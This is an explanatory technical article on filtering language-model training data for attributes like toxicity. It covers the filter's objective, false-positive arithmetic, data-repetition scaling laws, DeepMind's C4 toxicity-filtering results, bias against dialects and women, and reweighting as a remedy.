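# Filtering training data to control a model's attributes: what it costs, and the alternatives

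## What it means to filter training data for an attribute

Data filtering means deleting examples from a language model's training set because they contain something the developer does not want the model to produce. Developers and researchers use it to remove insults, threats, pornography and personal data such as home addresses, and more recently technical material on hacking and biological weapons. A classifier, a set of rules or a human reader flags the examples, the developer deletes them, and training runs as usual on the rest. Filtering is about the simplest way to control a model, but the usual complaint is that it makes the model worse at everything else.

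### How a language model learns

A language model takes a stretch of text and returns a probability for every token that could come next. A token is a short chunk of text, often only a few characters long. Training runs real text through the model and adjusts its internal numbers, called parameters, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Anthropic compares the result to a sophisticated autocomplete in its public notice on how it trains its Claude models.

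The formal name for this is maximum likelihood. Write $\pi_\theta$ for a model with parameters $\theta$, and $x$ for a document made of tokens $x_1, x_2, \ldots$ The probability of the document is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it, so its logarithm is a sum:

$$\log \pi_\theta(x) = \sum_j \log \pi_\theta(x_j \mid x_{<j})$$

Training looks for the parameters that maximize the total log-probability of all the documents. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) calls this the dominant approach. The cross-entropy loss is the same quantity with its sign flipped and averaged over tokens, so lower is better. A model that gives the actual next token a probability of 1/4 has a loss of ln 4, about 1.39, on that token. At a probability of 1/2, the loss falls to about 0.69.

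Training raises the probability of the token that occurred and lowers the probabilities of the others, because they must all add up to one. The model gives every token a raw score, then converts the scores into probabilities. If p is a token's current probability, one step of training raises the score of the token that occurred in proportion to 1 − p and lowers the score of every other token in proportion to its own p. A document is therefore a positive example of the tokens in it and a mild negative example of the other tokens that could have appeared in the same contexts.

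Developers train models in stages. The first is pretraining, a very large run on general text. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports pretraining on 23.8 trillion tokens. Later, much smaller runs, called fine-tuning, adapt the model to a task or a manner of answering. Developers can filter the data for either stage.

### The filter as an objective

An attribute is a property of text that a classifier or a rule can detect and that a developer wants more or less of. Whatever does the detecting is the oracle, the word that Meng, Mehrabi and colleagues use in *Attribute Controlled Fine-tuning for Large Language Models* (2024). Many oracles return a score instead of a yes or no, and then the developer has to choose a threshold above which an example goes. With $s(x)$ for the score of a document and $t$ for the threshold, training on filtered data maximizes the sum of

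$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \begin{cases} \log \pi_\theta(x) & \text{if } s(x) < t \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Korbak and colleagues define the same filter with a reward that is high for good text, so they keep documents that score above the threshold. In their toxicity experiments, a classifier called Detoxify scores every sentence, and the document's score is the average. A long, clean article with one toxic sentence is therefore kept whole, because that sentence barely changes the average, while a short comment containing the same sentence is removed entirely. They set the threshold at a percentile of the scores, which fixes in advance how much to delete. They then repeat the remaining documents until the model has trained on as many tokens as it would have without the filter, so filtering reduces the variety of the text but doesn't shorten the training.

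How much text is removed also depends on how crude the filter is. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) used a list of key terms to filter out biology relevant to weapons. Deleting every document the list flagged removed 9.36 percent of the documents in the last phase of pretraining. When a classifier reviewed the flagged documents first, the figure fell to 4.96 percent.

Because of the zero in the formula, a deleted document sends no training signal, so deleting it does not itself lower the probability of the insult it contains. The remaining documents make abuse less likely, but only in the contexts they contain. For example, a clean corpus has many continuations of "Thank you for your", none of them abusive, so training on it lowers the probability of abuse there. It has no examples of what follows an abusive line, so what the model writes after one depends on how it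 generalizes from other contexts and, in fine-tuning, on what remains from pretraining. Meng and colleagues likewise note that toxic prompts are out of distribution for a model fine-tuned on filtered text and may still trigger toxic replies.

Large developers routinely filter their training data but publish little about how they do it. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) mentions safety filtering, processes to reduce personal information, and screening for illegal content, possibly with keyword rules, hash-matching and classifiers. It doesn't give thresholds or state how much text was removed. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* names pornographic content, violent content, and content that breaks laws on child sexual abuse material as filtering targets. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 names deduplication and classification as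 methods but doesn't name any attribute they filter for.

### The objection

Meng and colleagues call filtering the most straightforward way to control an attribute during fine-tuning, but object that it tends to degrade performance, since it can remove large portions of the training set and "does not actively leverage negative examples". They make this objection while reviewing earlier work, without citing evidence for the degradation, and then introduce their own method, which penalizes a model for departing from an acceptable distribution of outputs. Many people in the field would still agree with the objection. It combines claims that can be true or false separately, and another claim is often made alongside them.

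Korbak and colleagues argued that filtering out all undesirable content "severely handicaps" language models, which they believed were already short of high-quality data. But removing text does not by itself make a model worse. Developers also filter out spam and garbled pages, and *Data Management For Training Large Language Models* (Wang, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) reports that this quality filtering usually improves a model even though it shrinks the data, although one study found losses from aggressive filtering. How much text an attribute filter removes depends on how common the attribute is in the corpus. A fine-tuning set rich in toxic language, like one that Meng and colleagues use, can lose a great deal, while general web text loses much less at any sensible threshold because toxicity is fairly rare in it.

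Another worry is that the filter distorts the mix of what remains. Korbak and colleagues warn that less diverse training data can make a model less robust and amplify social biases. Toxicity filtering is a well-known example. Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues noted in *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020) that toxicity detectors overestimate the toxicity of text that mentions a minority identity, such as "I'm a gay man", or whose author writes in African American English. A filter built on such a detector deletes harmless text by and about these groups along with the abuse. Wang and colleagues cite two studies from 2021 in which detoxifying the training data marginalized dialects and mentions of minorities in this way. A more accurate detector would reduce the damage, but adding more text from the same filtered source would not.

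The remaining objection is that filtering leaves the negative examples unused. The developer labels thousands of examples of what the model should avoid, then gives them zero weight in the training objective. This objection would hold even if the filter deleted very little and its oracle never erred.

Experiments can test these claims separately. Deleting the same amount of text at random shows how much the loss of quantity alone hurts performance. If the filtered model does worse than the one trained on randomly reduced data, the changed mix of text is the cause. To measure the effect of ignoring negative examples, one has to compare the filtered model with one trained on the flagged text under an objective other than plain imitation. Claims of "degradation" usually rest on comparing only filtered with unfiltered training, which cannot distinguish between these causes.

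### Changing behaviour and withholding knowledge

Much of the disagreement about filtering comes from confusing two goals: changing how a model behaves and preventing it from learning certain information. Filtering for toxicity serves the first goal. Being rude takes hardly any information, and a model that has learned every slur can still avoid using them. A model that moderates a forum needs to have learned them so that it can recognize abuse. Filtering out a field of science serves the second goal. The recipe for a pathogen is long, specific and hard to guess, so a model that was never trained on it cannot supply it, however a user phrases the request.

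O'Brien and colleagues, who filtered for knowledge, separate the two goals themselves and ask whether their results carry over to harmful behaviour in general. There is good reason to doubt that they do. The complaint about negative examples is weak against a knowledge filter, which is meant to leave the model ignorant of the deleted documents, but much stronger against a toxicity filter, where ignorance is at best a side effect. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) notes a similar contrast in earlier studies. Models pretrained on less toxic text got worse at telling whether new text was toxic, while models that had a field of knowledge filtered out could still reliably tell when a question belonged to that field.

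Even a knowledge filter controls only what the model stores in its parameters. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use dangerous information when the prompt supplied it, for instance through a search tool. The boundary of a field can also be hard to draw. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot removed cyber-related data from the training of its model Kimi K3.1 Pro while keeping general coding skills. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the model scored 81.0 percent on the company's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, against 90.5 percent for a similar version without the measures. Most of the ability remained after filtering, plausibly because finding a flaw in a program draws on the same understanding of code as writing one.

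### Measures of utility and toxicity

Developers need a measure of a model's quality to tell whether filtering made it worse. The most basic is held-out loss, the cross-entropy loss on text that the developer kept out of training. It is sensitive and takes little compute to measure, but it depends on the choice of held-out text. If that text includes toxic passages, a model filtered for toxicity will predict them badly, and its loss will rise even if filtering did only what the developer intended. Utility benchmarks, which are sets of tasks unrelated to the attribute, such as answering questions or classifying sentences, avoid this problem but are noisier.

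KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Draw text from a distribution $p$, check how much more probable $p$ made it than $q$ did, and average the logarithm of that ratio:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\left[\log \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\right]$$

The result is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. It also depends on the direction of the comparison. If there are only two possible continuations, and $p$ gives each a probability of 50 percent while $q$ gives them 90 and 10 percent, the divergence of $p$ from $q$ is 0.51 and that of $q$ from $p$ is 0.37. Korbak and colleagues used KL divergence as a rough gauge of general ability. They drew 4,096 samples from GPT-3, a far more capable model, and measured the probability their own small models assigned to them. They acknowledge that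 the gauge favours models trained the way GPT-3 was, so a model can score worse on it without getting worse at any task.

For toxicity, most of the older literature relies on the Perspective API, a free online classifier from Google's Jigsaw unit. It defines a toxic comment as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion, and it returns a score that can be read as a probability. Gehman and colleagues compared it with their own judgment on 100 web documents and 100 passages written by the model GPT-2. Agreement was 88 percent on the documents and 80 percent on the GPT-2 passages, which is the more relevant figure when the API is used to evaluate models.

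Their benchmark, RealToxicityPrompts, consists of about 100,000 beginnings of sentences from web pages, some 22,000 of them toxic in themselves. A model continues each prompt 25 times, and Perspective scores the continuations. Expected maximum toxicity is the highest of the 25 scores, averaged over prompts, and describes how bad the worst case is. The probability of toxicity is the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 continuations scores 0.5 or more. Gehman and colleagues ran the test on GPT-2 as released, and again after they had trained it further on either the non-toxic or the toxic part of a web corpus:

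| Model | Expected maximum toxicity, toxic prompts | Same, non-toxic prompts | Probability of toxicity, toxic prompts | Same, non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.75 | 0.51 | 0.88 | 0.48 |
| Further training on non-toxic text | 0.57 | 0.37 | 0.59 | 0.23 |
| Further training on toxic text | 0.85 | 0.69 | 0.96 | 0.77 |

These figures are less alarming than they sound, because each prompt gets 25 attempts. A model that wrote something toxic in only 2.6 percent of its samples, spread evenly across prompts, would reach 0.48. The second row is an early test of filtering before fine-tuning, and it fits the worry about toxic prompts. Fine-tuning on clean text halved the probability of toxicity after harmless openings but reduced it by only a third after toxic ones.

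ToxiGen, which Hartvigsen and colleagues released in 2022, is a large collection of machine-written statements about minority groups, some hateful and some benign. Few of the hateful ones contain slurs, so the collection covers a kind of toxicity that word lists miss. Researchers use it to test whether a model can tell hateful statements from benign ones, and as a source of prompts.

Any score of this kind misses whatever its classifier misses. The problem is worse when the same classifier both filters the training data and scores the model's output, as in the experiments of Korbak and colleagues, who graded their models' output with the scorers they had used in training. Toxic text that Detoxify misses would stay in the training data, appear in the samples and go uncounted in the results. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* sets 31 December 2026 as Perspective's last day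 and offers no help with moving to another tool. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) treats the closure as a lesson about the measurement infrastructure that language model evaluation depends on. From January 2027 nobody will be able to run the test that produced the table above on a new model, and scores from a different classifier will not be comparable with those figures.

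## How filtering changes the size and mix of the training set

### False positives

Suppose a corpus has 1,000,000 documents, 1 percent of them toxic, and the oracle catches 90 percent of the toxic ones while wrongly flagging 5 percent of the rest. Those are respectable error rates. The filter deletes 9,000 toxic documents and 49,500 clean ones, so about 85 percent of what the developer loses was clean. The trouble comes from the rarity of the attribute. Clean documents outnumber toxic ones 99 to 1, so a small error rate on clean text produces more deletions than a high success rate on toxic text. If a fraction $b$ of the documents has the attribute, and the oracle flags a fraction $r$ of those and a fraction $f$ of the others, the clean share of the deleted text is

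$$\frac{(1-b)f}{(1-b)f + br}$$

A stricter threshold removes more clean documents for each toxic one. Suppose the developer lowers the cut-off score until the classifier catches 98 percent of the toxic documents, but it now also flags 20 percent of the clean ones. The filter then deletes 9,800 toxic documents and 198,000 clean ones, so 95 percent of the deleted documents are clean. Compared with the looser threshold, it removes 800 more toxic documents and 148,500 more clean ones, or about 186 clean documents for each additional toxic one. These rates are invented, but the pattern is general, because a decent classifier gives its highest scores to the clearest cases, and lowering the cut-off brings in more harmless text.

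If 30 percent of the examples in a fine-tuning set are toxic, a filter with the original error rates deletes 2,700 toxic and 350 clean examples out of every 10,000. Only 11 percent of the deleted examples are clean, but the filter removes 30 percent of the set.

Developers choose strict thresholds anyway because they worry about the unwanted documents that a looser filter would miss. In *DETER* (2026), a study of how to keep medical knowledge out of a model, the threshold with the best F1 score, which balances catching every medical document against flagging only medical ones, would leave 15 percent of the medical documents in the corpus. A model's loss on medical text falls quickly when even a few get through. For its image generator DALL·E 2, OpenAI also preferred to delete too much rather than too little. *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* explains that OpenAI could teach the model more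 later, but that making a model forget is much harder. Its filters for violent and sexual images removed about 5 percent of the dataset, and most of those images broke no rule. *Building a Large Japanese Web Corpus for Large Language Models* (2024) describes the same choice and acknowledges that the resulting block list contains many harmless websites.

Strict filtering is easier to justify for removing knowledge than for making a model polite. A model can learn a recipe from a single document that the filter missed, but one insult among millions of polite pages hardly changes how the model talks, so a toxicity filter can miss some of its targets without much effect.

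Counting documents can also understate the loss. The Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus (C4) is a collection of English web pages from April 2019 that excludes every page containing any word on a list of "bad" words. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compared C4 with a version built without the list. Filtering with the list removed about 30 million of 395 million documents, under 8 percent, but 42 billion of 198 billion tokens, or 21 percent. The removed pages averaged about 1,400 tokens and the remaining ones about 430, presumably because a long page has more chances to contain a banned word. Filtering by Korbak and colleagues' averaged scores has the opposite bias, toward keeping long documents.

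### When lost data matters

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts a model's loss from its size and the amount of data. The best known is the Chinchilla law, which Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022:

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

$N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of training tokens, and $E$ is the loss that remains however large both become. Wang and colleagues report a fit with exponents of 0.34 for $N$ and 0.28 for $D$, multipliers of 406.4 for $A$ and 410.7 for $B$, and a value of 1.69 for $E$. Because the exponent on $D$ is small, the loss rises slowly as data is removed. For a model with 1.4 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, the formula gives a loss of about 2.35. The filter in the first example above deletes 5.85 percent of the documents. Deleting that much at random would add about 0.006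 to the loss, and deleting half the corpus would add about 0.07.

Even that is pessimistic, because it assumes that the model trains on fewer tokens. A developer can instead go over the remaining text more than once, as Korbak and colleagues did. Each full pass is called an epoch. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models to find out what repetition costs. They replaced $D$ in the formula with a smaller "effective" amount of data:

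$$D' = U + U R^{*}\left(1 - e^{-R/R^{*}}\right)$$

Here $U$ is the number of unique tokens, $R$ is the number of extra epochs after the first, and $R^{*}$ is a constant estimated at about 15. When $R$ is small, repeated text counts almost as much as new text. When $R$ is large, $D'$ levels off at 16 times $U$, and further training adds nothing. In one comparison, a model with 8.7 billion parameters trained for four epochs on 44 billion unique tokens ended with a loss only 0.5 percent higher than a model of the same size trained once on 178 billion. So discarding three quarters of the corpus without regard to content, and repeating the rest, had almost no effect on the loss.

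*Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) summarizes the practical limits from that work as negligible harm up to about 4 epochs, worthwhile gains up to about 16, and none beyond 40. The newest measurements are less generous. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, compared every repeated run with runs of the same model on fresh data. They found that a token in the second epoch was worth 0.87 to 1.02 of a fresh one, but that the value of repeats dropped to half after four or five epochs when the training budget was 20 tokens per parameter or less. With 300 tokens per parameter, that point came at about ten epochs. The extra loss compared with fresh data, in bits per byte of text, followed

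$$\Delta L = 0.0203\, z^{1.07}, \qquad z = (R_{\mathrm{ep}}-1)\,\frac{N}{U}$$

where $R_{\mathrm{ep}}$ is the total number of epochs. Repetition therefore costs more when there is less unique text for each parameter. On a fixed corpus, the best number of epochs fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion. Repeating too much can also do active harm. About a quarter of the repeated runs that Chai and Xiong could check against a single pass over the same data ended up worse than that single pass, which the formula for $D'$ does not allow.

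Better training methods can make up for some lost text. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) estimate that a technique based on random masking had the same benefit as having about 1.3 times as much unique data. That would offset the loss from a filter that deletes about 23 percent of a corpus at random.

For a developer with plenty of web text, the loss of quantity hardly matters at any sensible threshold, but it does matter for languages with little text online. Muennighoff and colleagues note that filtering one web corpus leaves on the order of 100 million tokens for Basque, Punjabi or Slovenian. The loss probably matters for fine-tuning too, where there is very little unique text per parameter, although these formulas describe training from scratch and give no number for that case. A small fine-tuning set may also contain only a few dozen examples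 of some kind of request, such as an abusive customer who gets a calm answer. An oracle that scores the whole exchange can flag every one of them, in which case filtering removes the calm answers along with the abuse.

### Filtering C4 for toxicity

The usual evidence that filtering damages a model comes from DeepMind. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) trained one 1.4-billion-parameter model on C4 and three more on filtered versions of it. To make each version, they removed documents that scored above a cutoff of 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05 on the Perspective API. They also trained a 417-million-parameter model on unfiltered C4 to help judge how bad the losses were. In the table, "least toxic" means held-out C4 documents that score below 0.1, and "most toxic" means those that score 0.5 or more.

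| Model | Documents kept | Loss, least toxic text | Loss, most toxic text | LAMBADA accuracy | Probability of toxicity, toxic prompts | Same, non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4B, no filter | 100% | 2.30 | 2.62 | 50.1% | 0.87 | 0.44 |
| 1.4B, threshold 0.2 | 85% | 2.33 | 3.16 | 48.5% | 0.63 | 0.28 |
| 1.4B, threshold 0.1 | 57% | 2.32 | 3.28 | 43.9% | 0.56 | 0.20 |
| 1.4B, threshold 0.05 | 22% | 2.47 | 3.52 | 34.9% | 0.41 | 0.17 |
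| 417M, no filter | 100% | 2.55 | 2.91 | 41.9% | | |

Welbl and colleagues found that a model trained on the most strictly filtered data had roughly the same loss on C4 as a whole as a model a third its size. The filter raised its loss by 7 percent on the least toxic text and by 34 percent on the most toxic. Its accuracy on LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can supply the last word of a passage from a novel, fell from 50.1 to 34.9 percent, well below the smaller model's.

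Much of this is less serious than it looks. The filter is meant to raise the loss on toxic text. The model trained with the strictest filter still had a lower loss than the small model on the least toxic text and on Wikipedia articles, where the losses were 3.14 and 3.19. None of the interventions that Welbl and colleagues tried, including the strictest filter, changed human raters' scores for the models' output by more than 1 percent for comprehensibility or consistency with the prompt, or by more than 4 percent for grammar.

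The thresholds are also very low. Welbl and colleagues mention 0.7 to 0.9 as the advisable range for content moderation. C4 had already been filtered with a word list, and only 0.6 percent of its documents score 0.5 or more. Even the mildest of the three filters removed 25 times that many. That filter still achieved more than half of the reduction in toxicity, lowering the probability of toxicity on toxic prompts from 0.87 to 0.63. It raised loss on the least toxic text by 0.03 and lowered the LAMBADA score by 1.6 points. The 35 percent LAMBADA score and the comparison with a model a third the size come from a stricter setting, which developers don't have to use.

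### Size or mix

Welbl and colleagues report no sign of overfitting on the smaller datasets. A model with too little data would probably overfit, meaning that it would start to memorize its training text and get worse on new text. The lack of overfitting suggests that having less data was not the main problem, and a rough calculation supports this.

All the models trained for 300,000 steps on batches of 256 sequences, or 76.8 million sequences in total. If each sequence was 2,048 tokens long, at the upper end of what was usual then, training covered about 157 billion tokens. The strictest filter left 78 million documents, or some 33 billion tokens if they were of average length for C4. Training would then have made fewer than five passes over the filtered data. Both formulas for repetition predict that this would raise the loss by about 0.01 per token. The measured increase on the least toxic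 text was 0.17, so on this estimate the smaller quantity of data accounts for about a twentieth of the increase.

The table is consistent with this. Tightening the threshold from 0.2 to 0.1 deleted another 28 percent of the corpus without raising the loss on the least toxic text, which jumped only at 0.05. Of the 209 million documents that survived the 0.1 threshold, the 0.05 threshold deleted 131 million, or 63 percent. Most of the "least toxic" test documents are therefore probably of a kind that the strictest filter removed from training, and the model predicted them badly because it had never seen anything like them.

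Scores on LAMBADA, which tests models on passages from novels, may have suffered for a similar reason. Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues (2023), in *Adding Instructions during Pretraining*, scored a corpus of 339 billion tokens with Perspective and found that 4.14 percent of the samples scored above 0.5, compared with 18 percent in BookCorpus2, a collection of books, and 11 percent in a collection of stories. Characters in fiction swear, fight and have sex, so a filter set at 0.05 probably removes a great deal of it.

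Welbl and colleagues did not train a model on a random 22 percent of C4, which would have allowed a direct comparison with their filtered model. The closest substitute is the four-epoch run of Muennighoff and colleagues, which kept about the same share of C4 and ended with a validation loss 0.5 percent higher. In a separate experiment, they kept the quarter of the corpus that a model trained on Wikipedia found easiest to predict, repeated it for almost two epochs, and got better scores on a set of 19 language tasks. Removing about three quarters of C4 can therefore harm a model, barely affect it or improve it, depending on which text is removed.

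Prabhumoye and colleagues kept the size of the training set fixed. They replaced the 4.14 percent of samples that scored above a moderate toxicity threshold of 0.5 with the same number of non-toxic samples. Average accuracy on five standard benchmarks, including LAMBADA, rose by less than 1 percent in models of 357 million and 1.3 billion parameters. But this filtering achieved less, reducing the probability of toxicity by 17 percent.

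*The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) compares filtered data with a random selection from the same corpus, a control that toxicity studies lack. Its filter is of a different sort, selecting text that matches the wording of benchmark questions. The filtered data gave accuracies 3 to 4 percentage points higher, and most of that advantage remained after training text that overlapped with the benchmarks was removed. A filter that shifted the mix away from what the benchmarks cover could presumably lower accuracy by as much. On web-scale corpora, then, most of the damage from a strict filter seems to come from the change in the mix, and more text from the same filtered source would not repair it.

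### What leaves with the flagged text

The C4 word list began as a way to stop a search engine from suggesting rude completions, and it includes ordinary words such as "sex". Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 of the documents it excluded into 50 clusters by topic. Only 16 clusters, with 31 percent of the documents, were largely sexual. Others dealt with science, medicine, law and politics. The list was more likely to exclude documents that mentioned sexual orientation than documents that mentioned race or ethnicity. In a small sample that the researchers read, 22 percent of the excluded documents mentioning "lesbian" and 36 percent of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual, and several were about same-sex marriage or dating.

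They also estimated the dialect of each document with a model built from geolocated tweets and US census data. The list removed 42 percent of the documents in African American English and 32 percent of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2 percent of those in White-aligned English. African American English makes up 0.07 percent of the documents in the finished corpus. The list was not the main reason the share is so small, because the removal rates imply that it would have been only about 0.11 percent without the list. Still, losing two fifths of its documents is a serious loss for a dialect that was already so rare.

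The effect carries over to the models. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) tested four ways of making GPT-2 less toxic. One was fine-tuning on non-toxic comments, and the other three changed how the model generates text without changing its training data. All four relied on the same kind of labelled comments. The paper then measured perplexity, the exponential of the cross-entropy loss, on harmless tweets. With one of the generation methods, PPLM, perplexity rose by a factor of 2.1 on White-aligned English and 4.3 on tweets that mention a minority identity. Perplexity also rose by a larger factor on African American English tweets than on their White-aligned equivalents, so a difference in topic cannot explain the gap.

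Human readers also found the detoxified models' continuations worse when the prompt was in African American English, and the biggest problem they found was that the models strayed off topic. Of the four methods, fine-tuning on clean data harmed the writing least, and it was the only one whose output readers did not rate as less fluent than the original model's.

Xu and colleagues attribute the disparity to the labels. Annotators who don't know African American English tend to mistake it for abuse, and a lot of real abuse is aimed at minorities, so their names turn up disproportionately in toxic comments. A classifier trained on such data learns to treat the dialect and the names as signs of toxicity. Stronger detoxification then increases the disparity. When the researchers increased the strength of another generation method, GeDi, the ratio of perplexity on African American English to that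 on White-aligned English rose from about 3 to almost 400. They acknowledge that part of the overall damage comes from training the models on website comments and testing them on tweets. Fine-tuning another copy on a random sample of the comments would have separated the two effects.

Welbl and colleagues measured the same thing for filtering before pretraining, where it is easier to interpret. Their unfiltered model predicted Wikipedia sentences about male and female actors about equally well, with losses of 3.412 and 3.414. Filtering raised the loss more for sentences about women. It also raised the loss more for sentences about Hispanic Americans than for those about any other ethnic group in the test, although the unfiltered model had predicted them better than sentences about European Americans (3.46 against 3.68). Filtering therefore created new gaps for gender and ethnicity. It also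 widened an existing gap for dialect, since the unfiltered model already had a loss of 5.53 on tweets in African American English and 4.77 on White-aligned tweets.

A small gap in loss is weak evidence that a filter is fair. Welbl and colleagues prove that if a filter on a model's output lets every text through with probability at least $\epsilon$, it can raise the loss per token on a text of $n$ tokens by no more than $-\ln(\epsilon)/n$. If a filter blocks 99 of every 100 texts about actresses, users will notice at once that the model almost never writes about actresses, but the loss per token on a 100-token text will rise by at most 0.046. Welbl and colleagues warn that training filters raise a similar concern.

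### Repairing the mix by reweighting

OpenAI trained DALL·E 2 on hundreds of millions of captioned images. To test its filters, it trained two copies of an earlier image model, one on the full dataset and one on the filtered one. For the prompt "a ceo", the model trained on the full dataset produced more men than women, while the model trained on the filtered dataset produced almost only men. Word counts from the captions helped explain the difference, since filtering had made "woman" 14 percent less frequent and "man" only 6 percent less frequent. OpenAI suspected that the original data showed women in sexual contexts more often than men, and that the filtering classifier might itself be biased. The *DALL·E 3 System Card* gave the same two explanations the following year.

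OpenAI compensated for its filter's effect on the mix of images by weighting the remaining images differently in training. In its example, a dataset has equal numbers of cat and dog photos, and a filter removes half the cats and three quarters of the dogs. Two thirds of the remaining photos then show cats. Counting each remaining dog photo twice in the training loss restores the balance.

With real images nobody has to list the categories. OpenAI trained a classifier on equal numbers of images from the unfiltered and the filtered dataset and had it guess which dataset each image came from. The weight of an image $x$ is then

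$$w(x) = \frac{P(\text{unfiltered} \mid x)}{P(\text{filtered} \mid x)}$$

If the classifier gives an image a 0.8 probability of coming from the unfiltered dataset, the image gets a weight of 0.8/0.2, or 4. By this estimate, images of its kind are four times as common in the unfiltered data as in the filtered data, so counting each one four times restores their share.

The classifier used for reweighting must not be too accurate. Filtering removes some images and leaves the rest unchanged, so every surviving image becomes more common by the same factor. A perfect classifier would therefore give them all the same weight, and reweighting would change nothing. OpenAI deliberately used a weak one, a linear classifier on top of a small image-recognition model. It could detect broad categories, such as pictures of women, without learning the filter's exact boundary. After reweighting, the frequencies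 of "man" and "woman" were both within 1 percent of their original values, and the retrained model behaved much more like the model trained on unfiltered data on the examples that had shown the problem.

The same method should work for text. The C4 word-list filter kept 58 percent of the documents in African American English and 93.8 percent of those in White-aligned English, so giving the remaining African American English documents a weight of about 1.6 would restore the original ratio. This is far less repetition than in an experiment cited by Muennighoff and colleagues, in which repeating 0.1 percent of the training data 100 times did significant harm.

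Still, reweighting can only amplify the documents that remain after filtering. It could raise the share of pages in African American English, but only using pages that contain no words from the list. If the filter has removed every document about a subject, reweighting can't restore that subject. A less strict threshold or a less biased oracle would keep some of those documents.

A developer can also add text to correct the balance. Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026), in *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, tried this with a small model and a corpus of about 100 million words, in which words for men were twice as frequent as words for women. For every sentence with a gendered term, they added a copy with the gender flipped, which made the corpus about 59 percent larger. At first the model learned some points of language more slowly, but with longer training it nearly matched its original performance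 and showed less preference for stereotypes. Adding the same number of random duplicates caused the same drop in performance but reduced the bias only slightly, so the reduction in bias came mainly from the better balance, not the extra text.

### Recent audits

Text filters have changed less than one might hope since C4. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and found that recent ones describe their filters less openly than those of a few years earlier. They then ran seven filters on samples of web pages from August 2024. In each sample of about 103,000 documents they identified the people named in the text, looked up their gender and origin, and counted the mentions that each filter would delete. "Post-colonial" in their terms covers people from formerly colonized countries and related minorities in Western ones.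 The figures are percentages of mentions removed:

| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word list used for C4 | 2.3 | 4.2 | 1.6 | 3.0 |
| Hate-speech word list | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Perspective, threshold 0.8 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| FastText toxicity classifier | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Profanity-check classifier | 0.21 | 0.89 | 0.22 | 0.52 |
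| Quality filter modelled on Wikipedia | 15.1 | 12.7 | 17.2 | 11.2 |
| Quality filter modelled on OpenWebText | 44.6 | 33.1 | 42.6 | 33.4 |

The word lists and toxicity classifiers remove a larger share of women's mentions than men's in almost every comparison, but the size of the gap varies widely. The C4 list removes mentions of Western women at nearly twice the rate of mentions of Western men, while Perspective at a threshold of 0.8 removes about one mention in a thousand from every group. The same classifier did a lot of damage in the DeepMind experiment at thresholds of 0.2 and below. This suggests that a developer can avoid most of the distortion by deleting only text with high toxicity scores, although milder abuse then stays in the training set.

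Part of the gap also comes from filters working as intended. Among Western women, the occupation that the filters removed most often was pornographic actor, and a developer who filters out pornography means to delete those pages. Even a perfect classifier would leave fewer women in the corpus if women appear more often in the material that the developer wants to remove. Reweighting the data can correct this part of the gap.

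Stranisci and Hardmeier also found that the classifiers flag different sentences as harmful. Of the sentences that the FastText classifier flagged, profanity-check flagged only 35.8 percent. Switching from one to the other would therefore change which abuse the model learns from, even if the amount of deleted text stayed about the same. The quality filters delete far more text but can't replace either classifier. The one modelled on Wikipedia removed 15 percent of the sentences that mention people but left about nine tenths of those that the toxicity filters had flagged.

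## What a model fails to learn without negative examples

### Ten hostile prompts

Suppose a fine-tuning set contains 1,000 exchanges between customers and an assistant. In 990 of them, the customer is neutral and the assistant replies politely. In the other 10, the customer is abusive, and the assistant is rude back in 9. A filter that identifies rude replies perfectly deletes those 9. This removes less than 1 percent of the data, so the objection about lost text hardly applies, but it leaves only one example of how to answer an abusive customer. The model's response to the next abusive customer then depends on how it behaved before fine-tuning and how far its politeness toward neutral customers carries over.

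An example with invented numbers illustrates how much the carry-over matters. Suppose pretraining left the model with a 60 percent chance of answering abuse rudely, and this habit weighs as much as 20 examples, 12 rude and 8 calm. Training on all 10 hostile exchanges would make the total 21 rude replies out of 30, or 70 percent. Training on the filtered set, which keeps only the one calm reply, would make it 12 out of 21, or 57 percent. Rewriting the 9 rude replies as calm ones instead of deleting them would make it 12 out of 30, or 40 percent. In this example, the filter keeps the data from making the model ruder but does little to reduce the rudeness it already had.

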